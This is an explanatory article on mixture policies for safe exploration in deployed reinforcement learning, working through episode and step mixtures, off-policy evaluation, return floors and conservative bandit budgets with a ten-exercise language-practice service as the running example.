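# Mixture policies for safe exploration in deployed reinforcement learning systems

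## The policy in service, exploration, and two ways of mixing them

Reinforcement learning is a class of methods for making decisions in sequence. A system takes an action, receives a numerical reward, moves to a new situation and acts again, and the methods adjust its choices to maximize the total reward. A poor action does little harm in a game or simulator, but it makes a working product worse for its users, and the product usually already has an acceptable decision rule, or policy. Li, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints*, write that system designers want the potentially better policy but are wary of how far performance may drop while the system learns it. One answer is a mixture policy, which follows the existing rule most of the time and, for a small share of the time, a second rule meant to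 gather information.

### A service that chooses ten exercises

The example throughout is a language-practice service that gives a learner ten exercises in a row on each visit. For each exercise, the service records a reward between 0 and 1, equal to the fraction that the learner completes. If a learner leaves early, the remaining exercises earn 0. The service has offered only reading exercises so far, but its developers suspect that listening exercises would work better.

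The *state* is the information available when the service decides: the learner's record and the exercises done so far in the visit. The *action* is the exercise it gives. A *policy*, written π, is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. An *episode* is one complete run of decisions, here a visit, and the *horizon* H is the number of steps in it, here 10. The *return* of a policy is its expected total reward over one episode:

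J(π) = E[ r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H ], when the system follows π.

The expectation averages over which learner arrives, which actions the policy draws and how the learner responds. With ten rewards between 0 and 1, J lies between 0 and 10. Suppose the policy now in service earns 0.6 per exercise on average, so its return is 6. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024), a textbook-length overview, uses "return" for the sum of rewards along a run and "value" for its expectation. Below, "return" means the expectation, and a visit's "total" means the sum of the rewards earned in that visit.

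A *deployment* is a period in which one fixed policy serves users while the system collects their data. Deployments matter because changing the policy is often slower than collecting data. In *Towards Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2022) point out that a new recommendation, teaching or treatment strategy must pass internal tests before release, whereas a service with many users can quickly collect a large batch of data once the policy is live. We assume the language service handles 10,000 visits per deployment.

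Treating each visit as a separate episode assumes that earlier visits don't affect later ones. That assumption is weaker for returning learners, since a discouraging visit on Monday may change what happens on Tuesday. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a similar difficulty within a long run of steps. The learning algorithm's actions may lead to a state very different from the one the old policy would have reached, which makes it hard to define a step-by-step comparison between the two.

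### Why the baseline's data are not enough

The *baseline policy* is the policy already in service, which performs acceptably. In the example, it never gives a listening exercise, so all else being equal, its logs would be the same whether those exercises earned 0.9 on average or 0.1. No analysis of those logs can distinguish the two cases, however many years they cover.

Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, call such missing actions "blind spots". They consider blind spots common in practice, especially when there are many possible actions. For example, a recommender with a large catalogue of films or music may show only a small percentage of it.

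Developers can partly get around this problem in two ways. They can predict the reward of an untried exercise from similar exercises, but the answer is then only as good as the prediction. They can also use the fact that a policy that omits an action in one situation may take it in a neighbouring one. *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (2022) builds an estimator for such policies, using situations near which the policy chooses both actions. For example, if the service gave listening exercises only to learners above a certain test score, developers could compare learners just above and just below the cut-off. A service that has never given anyone a listening exercise has no such cut-off, so it has to give one to somebody to gather this information. An *exploration policy* is a policy that a system runs to gather such information, and its return may be poor or unknown.

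### Judging one policy from another's data

Once the logs contain some listening exercises, developers can estimate how a policy would perform without putting it into service. Making this estimate from data that another policy collected is called *off-policy evaluation*. Its basic tool is *inverse propensity weighting*, where "propensity" means the probability with which the system chose the logged action.

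Take a single decision with two possible actions. Suppose the service gave a reading exercise with probability 0.9 and a listening exercise with probability 0.1. After 1,000 decisions the log holds 900 reading exercises with a combined reward of 540, and 100 listening exercises with a combined reward of 80. To evaluate a new policy π, developers multiply each reward by the probability that π would have chosen the same action, divide by the probability with which the service actually chose it, and average over all n decisions:

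estimate = (1/n) × Σ [ π(aᵢ | sᵢ) / π_log(aᵢ | sᵢ) ] × rᵢ

For a policy that always gives listening exercises, every reading outcome has weight 0 and every listening outcome has weight 1/0.1 = 10, so the estimate is 80 × 10 / 1,000 = 0.8. Each listening outcome counts for ten decisions because the service chose listening only one time in ten. For a policy that chooses between the two with equal probability, the reading outcomes contribute 540 × 0.5/0.9 = 300 and the listening outcomes 80 × 0.5/0.1 = 400, so the estimate is (300 + 400) / 1,000 = 0.7. One log can therefore be used to evaluate many candidate policies. Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026) consider this use in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, which studies a content platform that screens candidate recommenders on historical data before any live test.

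The estimate is unbiased, meaning right on average over repeated logs, if the logging policy gives positive probability to every action the new policy might take. Its spread around the true value depends on the amount of data. If the logging policy gives any of those actions zero probability, more data will not fix the estimate. Suppose the log came from the baseline alone and contains 1,000 reading exercises with a total reward of 600. The estimate for "always listening" is then 0 because no logged action matches, although the true value may be 0.8.

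The direction of this error depends on the scale of the rewards, which is arbitrary. Sachdeva and colleagues prove that the estimate falls short by exactly the expected reward on the missing actions. With rewards between 0 and 1, this makes untried actions look worthless and favours the status quo. With rewards between −1 and 0, a missing action counts as 0, the best possible score, so the error favours untried actions. In their example on the second scale, a good policy is worth −0.1 and a bad one −0.7. If the bad policy gives at least 0.6 of its probability to actions absent from the log, a learner that maximises the weighted estimate may select it even with infinite data.

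The weight for a whole visit is a ratio of probabilities for the entire sequence of actions. Murphy shows that the developers can compute it from the two policies' own probabilities, because the probabilities of the learner's responses appear in both the numerator and the denominator and cancel. When the logging policy chooses afresh in each state, the ratio is a product of ten factors, one per exercise.

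### One draw per visit or one per exercise

A *mixture policy* follows an exploration policy with probability α, called the *exploration share*, and the baseline otherwise. Suppose the developers write an exploration policy that gives a course of ten listening exercises, each building on the last, and set α = 0.1.

In an *episode mixture*, the service picks a policy at random once per visit, before the learner's first exercise. Nine times in ten it picks the baseline, and the learner gets ten reading exercises, as before. One time in ten it picks the exploration policy, and the learner gets the whole listening course. The service doesn't switch policies during the visit, even if the learner is struggling by the third exercise.

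A *step mixture* draws one of the two policies at random before each exercise. In one visit, it might draw the baseline for the first three exercises, the exploration policy for the fourth, and the baseline for the rest. The learner reads three texts, hears one recording, and returns to reading. From the fifth exercise, the baseline is choosing for a learner who has just worked through a recording, a state the baseline never produced on its own. The learner would get a second listening exercise only if a later draw selected the exploration policy.

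If learners stay to the end, both mixtures give an average of one listening exercise per visit, or 10,000 over the deployment. The episode mixture concentrates these exercises in about 1,000 visits, while the step mixture spreads them over about 6,500, because its chance of a visit with no exploratory draw is 0.9¹⁰, or 35 per cent. The chance that a given visit contains ten exploratory draws is 0.1 under the episode mixture and one in ten billion under the step mixture. Developers using the step mixture therefore learn a good deal about single recordings in ordinary visits, but almost nothing directly about whether the *course* works.

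Step-level exploration is the most common kind. Its standard form, ε-greedy, takes a random action with a small probability ε at each step. *When should agents explore?* (Pîslar, Szepesvari and colleagues, 2021) compares this pattern to learning to ride a bicycle by twisting the handlebar once every few minutes. In the paper's experiments on seven Atari games, the overall amount of exploration was not enough to predict performance, and periods of exploration lasting several steps but less than a full episode did better than either step-level or episode-level switching. The result supports the claim that timing matters, but it leaves open which timing suits a service, because the experiments used simulated games without users.

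The two mixtures also differ in how much exploration can reduce the return. Under an episode mixture, each visit follows a single policy, so the return is exactly the weighted average (1 − α)J(baseline) + αJ(exploration). The safety guarantee for mixtures depends on this identity. A step mixture has no such identity, because one exploratory action can reduce the reward from later steps. Suppose, at the extreme, that any listening exercise makes the learner quit at once with a reward of 0. The episode mixture then loses the reward from only the one visit in ten that it gave to exploration, and its return is 0.9 × 6 = 5.4. Under the step mixture, the learner completes the h-th exercise only if none of the first h is a listening exercise, which has probability 0.9ʰ. The return is therefore 0.6 × (0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9¹⁰), or about 3.5, so the loss is about four times as large for the same share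 of exploration.

Inverse propensity weights also differ between the two mixtures. In a step mixture, the probability of an action depends only on the current state. It is 0.9 times the baseline's probability plus 0.1 times the exploration policy's. In an episode mixture, it also depends on the visit so far, since a learner who has had one listening exercise is certain to get another. Huang and colleagues class such a mixture as "non-Markov" for this reason. The correct weight for an episode mixture uses the probability of the whole sequence. The full listening course has probability 0.1, so its weight is 10. Under the step mixture, the same ten exercises would have weight 10¹⁰.

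Published notation does not reliably distinguish step mixtures from episode mixtures. Li and colleagues write a step mixture with a plus sign and an episode mixture with a circled plus. Huang and colleagues use the plus sign for a mixture that draws a policy once per episode. *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety* (2026) uses a sum of the same form, with a share that starts at zero and rises gradually. Each symbol below has one meaning throughout, and the kind of mixture is named wherever it matters.

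| Symbol | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| π_b | baseline policy | reading exercises only |
| π_e | exploration policy | a course of ten listening exercises |
| α | exploration share | 0.1 |
| H | horizon | 10 |
| J(π) | return of policy π | J(π_b) = 6; J(π_e) unknown, from 0 to 10 |
| J_min | lowest acceptable return | 5.4 |
| J(π_b) − J_min | safety margin | 0.6 |

### Four meanings of "safe"

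Researchers may mean quite different things when they call an exploration method safe. The weakest guarantee is that the expected return stays above a floor in each deployment. Huang and colleagues state a version with a moving floor, in which each newly deployed policy must have a return no more than a small amount below its predecessor's. The return is averaged over all learners and, for a mixture, over its own random draws.

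A stricter requirement applies the floor to every episode. Li and colleagues require that, with high probability, the policy in use has an expected return of at least J_min in each episode of the learning process. An individual visit's total may still fall below J_min. While the policy stays fixed, this requirement is the same as a floor on the deployment's average, because every visit has the same expected total. The two differ when an algorithm changes its policy between visits, because a good average can then include visits that ran under a poor policy.

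With an episode mixture, the guarantee also depends on whether one takes the expectation before or after the draw. Every visit to the language service has an expected total of at least 5.4 before the draw, but one visit in ten then runs under a policy whose return might be 0. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the policy drawn by their own algorithm, which is based on episode mixtures, may fall below the threshold, and that their guarantee holds only if the expectation includes the randomness of the draw.

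A safety rule can also apply to cumulative reward. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* requires that the learning system's expected reward, summed since learning began, never fall significantly below the baseline's. *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2023) applies the check at each episode. Under a cumulative rule, good earlier episodes can offset a bad one. Suppose the total may not fall more than 10 per cent below the baseline's, and the baseline has an expected return of 6 per visit. After running the baseline for nine visits, the service has an expected total of 54. It may then run a policy with a return of 0 on the tenth visit, because 54 is exactly 90 per cent of 60, although that visit would violate a floor of 5.4 per episode. Li and colleagues object to cumulative rules for this reason. They give the example of a robot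 learning to walk, which could be damaged on one attempt even if its long-run average is good.

The remaining meaning is that no single episode goes badly. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) distinguishes limits on the *expected* cost of an episode from limits that the actual cost must satisfy with probability 1. Limits on the probability of ever entering an unsafe state fall between the two. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that a suitable choice of cost can make a limit on expected cost imply a limit on this probability, but that the two are still not equivalent.

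A small example in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) shows that damage can vary widely between episodes even when its average stays within a limit. A system may go left, which earns one unit of reward and does one unit of damage, or right, which does neither. If damage must never exceed 5, the best policy goes left five times and then right, and every episode ends with damage of exactly 5. If *expected* damage must stay within a limit c, the best policy goes left with probability c/(1 + c) at each step. For c = 5, that probability is 5/6 and average damage is again 5, but one episode in six has no damage and about 16 per cent have 10 or more.

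The basic guarantee for mixture policies concerns expected return in a deployment. If the mixture is fixed, the guarantee also applies to the expected return of each episode, judged before the draw, and so to the expected cumulative total. It does not limit how badly a single visit can go. In the language service, 1,000 of the 10,000 visits could each have a total of 0 while the return stayed at 5.4. The baseline may be no better, since a return of 6 could come from four visits in ten earning nothing and the other six earning full marks. The guarantee also does not cover harm that the reward leaves out. If a recording distresses learners who still complete it, J does not fall, so a developer who wants to limit the distress has to measure it as a separate cost, as the formulations that Wachi and colleagues survey do.

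## The case for a small fixed share of exploration

Developers usually can't say in advance how badly an exploration policy will perform, because they run it to find out. Giving it a small fixed share limits the possible loss without an estimate of the policy's quality or a model of how learners respond. If the service draws a policy once per visit and chooses the exploration policy with a fixed probability α, then α limits the proportion of the return that can be lost to exploration, however badly that policy performs.

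### One number bounds the loss

If the service makes its draw at random, whoever the learner is, the return of the episode mixture is the weighted average given earlier:

J(mixture) = (1 − α) J(baseline) + α J(exploration)

Subtracting this from J(baseline) gives the loss:

J(baseline) − J(mixture) = α [ J(baseline) − J(exploration) ]

If rewards are never negative, J(exploration) is at least 0. The loss is therefore at most αJ(baseline), and the mixture keeps at least (1 − α)J(baseline).

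Suppose the baseline in an improved version of the language service earns 8 of the 10 possible points per visit, the exploration policy earns 3, and α is 0.02. The mixture's return is then 0.98 × 8 + 0.02 × 3 = 7.9 points per visit. If the exploration policy earned nothing, the return would fall by only 0.06, to the floor of 0.98 × 8 = 7.84. The developers can state this floor before the first exploratory visit.

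The same formula gives the largest acceptable share of exploration. If the lowest acceptable return is 7.6, the safety margin is 0.4, and any α up to 0.4/8 = 0.05 keeps the return at or above the minimum. This requires a reliable lower bound on J(baseline), which developers can get from the service's own records. A purely relative promise, such as "exploration will reduce the return by at most 2 per cent", doesn't require that bound.

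Such a simple rule is also easy to maintain and check. Developers can replace the exploration policy without recalculating the floor, and a programming error in the new policy doesn't change the floor as long as the random draw still works. An auditor can test the draw by counting the exploratory visits, which should number about 200 in 10,000, with a standard deviation of 14. The other 9,800 or so visits act as a control group, so plain averages over the two groups estimate each policy's return.

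The identity also holds for any cost the service measures. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Zuo and Stradi, 2026) uses it in an algorithm that must keep expected costs within set limits in every episode. The algorithm runs an episode mixture of a known safe policy and a newly learned one. Its expected count of each action in each state is therefore the weighted average of the two policies' expected counts, and so is every expected cost. The algorithm varies the share as its cost estimates improve, whereas developers who fix the share need to know only the largest possible cost.

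Suppose the developers score distress from 0 to 10 per visit, and the baseline averages 0.1. With α = 0.02, the mixture's average cannot exceed 0.98 × 0.1 + 0.02 × 10, or about 0.3. This bound is low on the scale but about three times the baseline average, so the guarantee is less reassuring for harms that the baseline rarely causes.

### A weaker floor for step mixtures

A step mixture gives a weaker guarantee because an exploratory action can affect the rest of the visit. To find a floor without knowing those effects, count only the visits in which all H draws select the baseline, and treat every other visit as worth 0. Each draw selects the baseline with probability 1 − α, so all H do so with probability (1 − α)ᴴ. These visits have the same distribution as ordinary baseline visits, and their expected total is J(baseline). With non-negative rewards, therefore:

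J(step mixture) ≥ (1 − α)ᴴ J(baseline)

For α = 0.02 and H = 10, the multiplier is 0.98¹⁰, or about 0.817, and the floor is about 6.5. The possible loss is about 1.46, about nine times the 0.16 possible under the episode mixture with the same α.

A service could fall to this floor if learners earn nothing until a final test at the tenth exercise, worth up to 10 points, and any listening exercise makes them leave. One exploratory draw anywhere in the visit would then reduce the return to zero. If the service gives credit throughout, the floor is higher, because an exploratory draw at the seventh exercise does not affect the rewards from the first six. When the baseline earns 0.8 at every exercise, the floor becomes 0.8 × (0.98 + 0.98² + … + 0.98¹⁰), or about 7.2. If exercises don't affect one another and each listening exercise earns 0.3, the step mixture has the same return as the episode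 mixture, 7.9.

Developers who want the original floor of 7.84 from a step mixture, without relying on any of these details, need a share that satisfies (1 − share)¹⁰ = 0.98. That share is 1 − 0.98^(1/10), or about 0.2 per cent, which is close to α/H. It produces less exploratory data. If learners stay to the end, 10,000 visits include about 200 exploratory exercises under this step mixture, compared with about 2,000 under the episode mixture. If rewards are also spread evenly over the visit, a share of about 0.37 per cent would be enough, which gives roughly 370 exploratory exercises.

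### Improving the safe policy between deployments

Mixing 2 per cent exploration into a fixed baseline collects new data, but the other 98 per cent of visits do not improve until someone uses those data to change the baseline. An experiment on recommendations suggests that using the same algorithm to learn the new policy and to explore, under a single safety requirement, works poorly.

*Safely Exploring Novel Actions in Recommender Systems via Deployment-Efficient Policy Learning* (Kiyohara, Narita and colleagues, 2025) describes tests in a simulated film recommender built from about a million real ratings. The existing policy could recommend 800 films, and the researchers added 200 new ones. Their safety-constrained algorithm had to find a policy that would, with high probability, reach at least 95 per cent of the existing policy's performance. It almost always succeeded but barely recommended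 the new films. The logs contained no outcomes for those films, so there was little evidence that recommending one was safe. Algorithms without the constraint sometimes performed far worse than the existing policy.

Huang and colleagues divide the work between two policies instead. A *pessimistic policy* acts as if uncertain options were as bad as the data allow, and so avoids them. An *optimistic policy* acts as if they were as good as the data allow, and so tries them. Their Mixture Policy Strategy, which they set out in an appendix, repeats these steps for each deployment:

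1. Pool the data from all earlier deployments. (The printed algorithm also lists the current deployment's data, which do not exist yet. This appears to be an indexing slip.)
2. Learn a pessimistic policy from the pool with an offline algorithm, meaning one that works from stored data alone.
3. Compute an optimistic policy from the same pool with an algorithm designed for exploration in large batches.
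4. Form an episode mixture that follows the optimistic policy with probability α and the pessimistic policy otherwise.
5. Deploy the mixture, collect N episodes and return to step 1.

In the language service, the first pessimistic policy could be the reading-only baseline. The optimistic policy would give listening exercises in the situations where the data leave their effect most uncertain. Once the exploratory visits had shown that listening exercises work for intermediate learners, for example, the next pessimistic policy could give those learners listening exercises in the other 98 per cent of visits.

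The strategy is meant to satisfy Huang and colleagues' moving floor. They allow a small drop, ε, from one deployment to the next because a policy that never visits unfamiliar states cannot discover a near-optimal one. Write πₖ for the mixture in deployment k. Their improvement property is

J(πₖ) − J(πₖ₋₁) ≥ J(pessimistic policy k) − J(πₖ₋₁) − O(α),

where O(α) means an amount no larger than some constant times α. The episode-mixture identity supplies the constant. Relative to the current pessimistic policy, exploration can cost at most α times that policy's return. With rewards between 0 and 1, this is at most αH, or 0.2 points per visit in the example.

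Suppose the first deployment had a return of 7.9, as above, and the offline algorithm then finds a policy with a return of 8.3. The property guarantees an improvement of at least 8.3 − 7.9 − 0.2 = 0.2. If the new optimistic policy earns only 1, the actual return is 0.98 × 8.3 + 0.02 × 1, or about 8.15, which is an improvement of 0.25. If the algorithm finds nothing better than the old policy and exploration earns 0, the return falls from 7.9 to 7.84.

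If the floor moves with each deployment, ten successive deployments with ε = 0.2 could lower the return from 8 to 6 without breaking the rule. Exploration at a fixed share cannot cause this decline, because the return lost to exploration in each deployment is a fraction of the current pessimistic policy's return and does not carry over to the next deployment. Such a decline would have to come from the pessimistic policies themselves. In this version of the scheme, α therefore bounds only the risk that exploration adds, and the remaining risk depends on the offline algorithm.

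*Baseline bootstrapping* is one way for an offline algorithm to meet that responsibility. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) explains that the method copies the baseline's probabilities for every state-action pair that appears in the data fewer than a set number of times, and looks for improvements only among the other pairs. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017) proves that, with high probability, the resulting policy is at most a small amount worse than the baseline. The mixture still needs its optimistic part because the language service's baseline gives listening exercises with probability 0, and an algorithm that copies this zero will never collect the examples it would need to revise it.

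Huang and colleagues present the strategy as an extension that may merit further investigation. They state that their exploration algorithms are still guaranteed to find a near-optimal policy if each deployment collects on the order of N/α episodes instead of N.

*Tiered Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) analyses a similar division of labour in more detail. An exploring policy serves users who accept more risk, such as paid testers or customers of a free tier, and a pessimistic policy serves everyone else. The paper measures *regret*, the total reward lost during learning relative to the best policy. If the best action in each state beats every inferior one by at least some fixed gap, the second group's regret stays below a constant however long the service runs. When one learning policy serves everybody, regret must grow in proportion to the logarithm of the number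 of episodes. Without such a gap, separating the two groups brings no benefit in the worst case.

That analysis assumes that paid testers and paying customers respond to the service in the same way, which may well be false. Choosing the exploratory visits at random avoids this problem, but then the people who bear the risk have not volunteered for it.

### Older uses of the same blend

Researchers were mixing old and new policies long before anyone proposed the Mixture Policy Strategy, though for a different purpose. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to prevent a learning algorithm from making its own policy worse. An algorithm that estimates the value of each action imperfectly, and then switches to whichever actions look best, can end up with a poorer policy than it started with. Their method, *conservative policy iteration*,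 goes only part of the way:

π_new(a | s) = (1 − β) π(a | s) + β π′(a | s)

This is a step mixture. Its weight is β, not α, because the algorithm expects π′ to be better, whereas an exploration policy may be much worse.

Kakade and Langford count later rewards for less, multiplying by a factor γ at each step, and rescale the result so that a policy's value V lies between 0 and the largest single reward, R. They define the *policy advantage*, A, as the average gain from letting π′ choose one action and then returning to π, taken over the states that π visits. Let m be the largest absolute value of this one-action gain in any state. Their improvement bound is

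V(π_new) − V(π) ≥ [ β / (1 − γ) ] × [ A − 2βγm / (1 − γ(1 − β)) ].

The term with A is what the gain would be if the mixture kept visiting the same states as π. The other term is a penalty for the change in the states it visits. For small β the gain is proportional to β and the penalty to β², so a positive A guarantees improvement if β is small enough. Setting β = (1 − γ)A/(4R) guarantees a gain of at least A²/(8R). With γ = 0.9, R = 1 and A = 0.1, β is 0.0025 and the guaranteed gain is 0.00125, so the provably safe steps are tiny.

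Like the step-mixture floor, the proof relies on the probability (1 − β)ᵗ that none of the first t actions came from π′. The underlying idea, described in *Safe Policy Iteration*, is that similar policies visit similar states, so the old policy's values remain a good guide to the new policy's performance.

The bound also applies when π′ is an exploration policy. A is then usually negative, and the loss is, to a first approximation, β|A|/(1 − γ). For a mildly bad exploration policy, this can be a much tighter bound than one that treats every disturbed visit as worthless. But developers can calculate it only if they know A and m, which measure the exploration policy's quality. With a fixed episode share, they don't need these measurements.

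Conservative policy iteration gets its exploration from restarts rather than from its policy mixture. Kakade and Langford assume that the algorithm can restart from states drawn from a distribution the developers choose, which is possible in a simulator but not with a learner halfway through a course. Their improvement guarantee applies to performance from those restart states. They acknowledge that an update cannot, in general, improve both this and performance from the real starting states.

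Unlike the episode-mixture floor, Kakade and Langford's guarantee depends on the quality of an estimate, and sources differ on how accurate that estimate must be. Eshwar, Gopalan and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Critics*, trace two widely used training algorithms, TRPO and PPO, back to the same idea of cautious updates. They write that the guarantees of such updates assume accurate value estimates for every state and action, which is unrealistic in large problems. Kakade and Langford's own condition is milder, since it limits the error for the worst action in each state, averaged over the states visited.

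Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, found conservative policy iteration impractical as a safety method. On a 16-square grid, it needed more episodes to justify a single policy change than their whole experiment covered. They add that Kakade and Langford's analysis was meant to show how the method scales, not to provide a practical guarantee.

Thomas and colleagues' own algorithm also blends an old and a new policy at every step, but does so to prevent overfitting. With little data, a search over all policies tends to pick one that looks excellent by chance and then fails a safety test on fresh data. They therefore restrict the search to *mixed policies*, which can move only part of the way from the old policy to a new one. If the weight on the new policy is 0.5 and the old policy takes an action with probability 0.4, the blend must take it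 with a probability between 0.2 and 0.7. They set the weight by cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back part of the data as a check. In a simulation of driving a weak car up a hill, the restriction reduced the data needed for a safe improvement from 900 episodes to 400 under their strictest test.

Both of these methods give weight to a new policy because they expect it to do well, and they reduce that weight when there is little evidence about it. A fixed exploration share instead assigns visits to a policy because there is little evidence about it. *Diverse Exploration for Fast and Safe Policy Improvement* (2018) makes a similar distinction, noting that conservative policy iteration and related safe improvement methods do not actively explore.

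### What the guarantee assumes

The derivation treats 0 as the lowest possible return. If a single reward can be as low as r_min, the loss is at most α[J(baseline) − H × r_min]. Shifting every reward by the same amount doesn't change this maximum. If 1 is subtracted from every reward, the baseline earns −2, the worst possible visit earns −10, and the maximum loss is still 0.02 × 8 = 0.16. But if a heavier penalty meant that a disastrous visit could count as −1,000, a 2 per cent share could reduce the average return by about 20 points per visit. To keep the loss within 0.16, the developers would have to explore in only about one visit in 6,300. If rewards have no lower limit, no positive share of exploration can guarantee a minimum average return.

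The guarantee is also relative to a baseline that may deteriorate. If learners' needs change and the baseline's return falls from 8 to 6, the guaranteed 98 per cent falls from 7.84 to 5.88. Thomas and colleagues warn that any method that predicts the future from past data faces this problem, and note that companies commonly retrain their advertising policies every day because of it. Operators can at least see the decline under the mixture, because nearly all visits still follow the baseline.

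Episodes must not affect one another. Suppose a learner makes ten visits, each with its own draw. The chance of at least one exploratory visit is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18 per cent. If a single bad visit drives the learner away for good, visits are like the exercises in the step mixture, and the weaker floor applies to the learner's total. The developers can fix this by drawing once per learner instead of once per visit, so that an "episode" covers the learner's whole time with the service. Fewer learners then get the exploration policy, but those who do have it for much longer. This doesn't help if learners affect each other, for example by competing for the same human tutors.

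If the safe part of the mixture is itself a learned policy, the offline algorithm must be sound, and its errors can add up over deployments. Suppose each new policy has at most a 5 per cent chance of falling below the required return. Thomas and colleagues originally put the chance of at least one such failure, over any number of rounds, at no more than twice that. *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrects the limit to 5 per cent times the number of rounds, or 50 per cent after ten. The true risk may be much lower. In the original experiments, the algorithm wrongly declared a policy safe in fewer than 0.6 per cent of cases, although the tests allowed 5 per cent. Developers can avoid this risk entirely by keeping the original baseline as the safe part, but then what they learn from the 2 per cent of visits used for exploration never improves the other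 98 per cent.

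## The case for adjusting the share as evidence comes in

A fixed share stays the same whatever the exploratory visits reveal. The language service has a baseline return of 8 and a minimum of 7.6, and its developers set α at 0.05 because the exploration policy might earn nothing. If the first few deployments show that the policy earns at least 7 per visit, a share of 0.4 would be safe, since 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 7 = 7.6. A service that stayed at 0.05 would collect an eighth of the exploratory data it could have. If later data show that the exploration policy earns at least 7.6, the service can meet the minimum without using the baseline.

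A fixed share can also be too large at the start if the developers guess it instead of calculating it from the worst case. A team that expects the exploration policy to earn at least 6 might choose α = 0.2. If the policy earns nothing, the mixture's return falls to 6.4. Developers can instead start with a share that is safe even in the worst case and raise it only as far as the data justify.

### Saving reward to pay for exploration

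In the oldest version of this idea, the safety limit applies to the running total. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) describes a fictional company, Zonlex, whose manager wants to try new website content but cannot afford to be more than 10 per cent below current revenue at any point. The manager could send a fixed 10 per cent of traffic to the alternatives, as internet companies commonly do. But if the best two options perform similarly, finding the better one may take too long, and stopping early gives up the possible gain.

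The setting is the *bandit problem*, in which a system repeatedly picks one of several actions and no choice affects later rewards. The system keeps a *budget*, equal to its expected reward so far minus 90 per cent of what the default action would have earned. In the simulation, the default earns 0.5 per round, so the required minimum is 0.45 per round and each default round adds 0.05 to the budget. An untried action might earn 0, so trying it could use up 0.45, which is what nine default rounds add. Once the data show that the action earns at least 0.35, the possible loss drops to 0.1, or two default rounds, and once they show that it earns at least 0.45, trying it no longer puts the budget at risk.

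A random mixture would allow the same proportions of exploration as the budget, but it would assign exploration by chance instead of spacing it out over time. With a margin of 0.05, the safe share is 0.05/0.5 = 0.1 for the untried action and 0.05/0.15 = 1/3 for the action that earns at least 0.35.

Wu and colleagues' algorithm, Conservative UCB, repeats these steps in each round:

1. Compute an upper and a lower confidence bound on the average reward of every action.
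2. Select the action with the highest upper bound, as the standard algorithm UCB does.
3. Work out the budget that would remain after taking that action, counting each exploratory action, past or present, at its current lower bound.
4. Take the action if that budget is not negative. Otherwise, take the default.

Because the third step uses current bounds, new data can raise the value credited to earlier exploration and so free up more of it.

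A simpler method plays only the default until it has accumulated enough tolerated loss to cover unrestricted learning. Wu and colleagues show that this multiplies regret by a factor of order 1/(tolerated fraction × default reward), which is 20 in the example. Conservative UCB adds a term to the regret that, apart from logarithmic factors, does not grow with the number of rounds. They also prove that no algorithm can avoid a term of this kind in the worst case, and that the term doubles when the tolerated loss is halved. This lower bound holds even if the company cares only about its final total.

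The simulation included one action worth 0.6 and three worth 0.4. Over about 4,000 runs, Conservative UCB with a 10 per cent tolerance eventually did nearly as well as ordinary UCB on average. Another algorithm, which had to meet the requirement only at the end, had low regret but broke the requirement in early rounds. *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020) reports a similar contrast. Ordinary UCB explored heavily at first and drove the budget below zero, while the conservative algorithms met their constraint but had somewhat higher regret.

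These budgets count expected rewards. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) sets the floor on rewards actually received, which is closer to what a company like Zonlex needs to pay its bills. Bad luck can then use up the budget even when every action was reasonable.

*Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* extended the budget to problems where actions affect later states. Li and colleagues cite a lower bound that Yang and colleagues proved for such problems in 2022. Write S for the number of states, A for the number of actions, K for the number of episodes, d for the safety margin and Δ for the amount by which the baseline falls short of the best policy. Ignoring constants and logarithms, regret must then be at least of order

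√(H³SAK) + H³SAΔ / [d(d + Δ)].

The first term is the loss from learning itself. It grows with the square root of the number of episodes, so the average loss per episode tends to zero. The second is a one-time loss from protecting the baseline. It is larger when the margin is small, and it disappears if the baseline is already the best policy, because following the baseline while waiting to explore then loses no reward.

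*Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) applies cumulative protection directly to a mixture. It covers systems that choose a set of items in each round, such as the links on a route, where the loss from each item is observed. Its algorithm, DUET, first gives the baseline and a learning algorithm equal weight. It doubles the learner's weight when the estimated losses show a large enough advantage over the baseline. If the learner has done too badly against the best fixed choice, DUET restarts it with a lower weight and a larger allowance for error, so the learner's share can fall as well as rise. DUET's expected total loss relative to the baseline grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds.

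An initial share of one half would be reckless if every episode had to meet a floor. DUET also needs a baseline that tries every item with positive probability, and the reading-only baseline does not do this. Hu and colleagues prove that without this property, guaranteeing at most logarithmic loss relative to the baseline can force regret to grow at least in proportion to T/log T, where T is the number of rounds. When the baseline has this property, DUET's regret grows no faster than √T, ignoring logarithmic factors.

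### Setting the share for each episode

Li and colleagues point out that a system can't build up a budget and use it later when every episode must meet the floor. It has to balance exploration against the baseline in expectation within a single episode, which a random draw makes possible.

Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, give a rule for choosing the odds of that draw. Their algorithm is called Safe Optimistic Policy Search, or S-OPS. Let c be the limit on the expected cost of an episode, b the baseline's expected cost, and w an upper bound on the expected cost of a candidate policy. If w is above c, S-OPS runs the baseline for the whole episode with probability

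(w − c) / (w − b)

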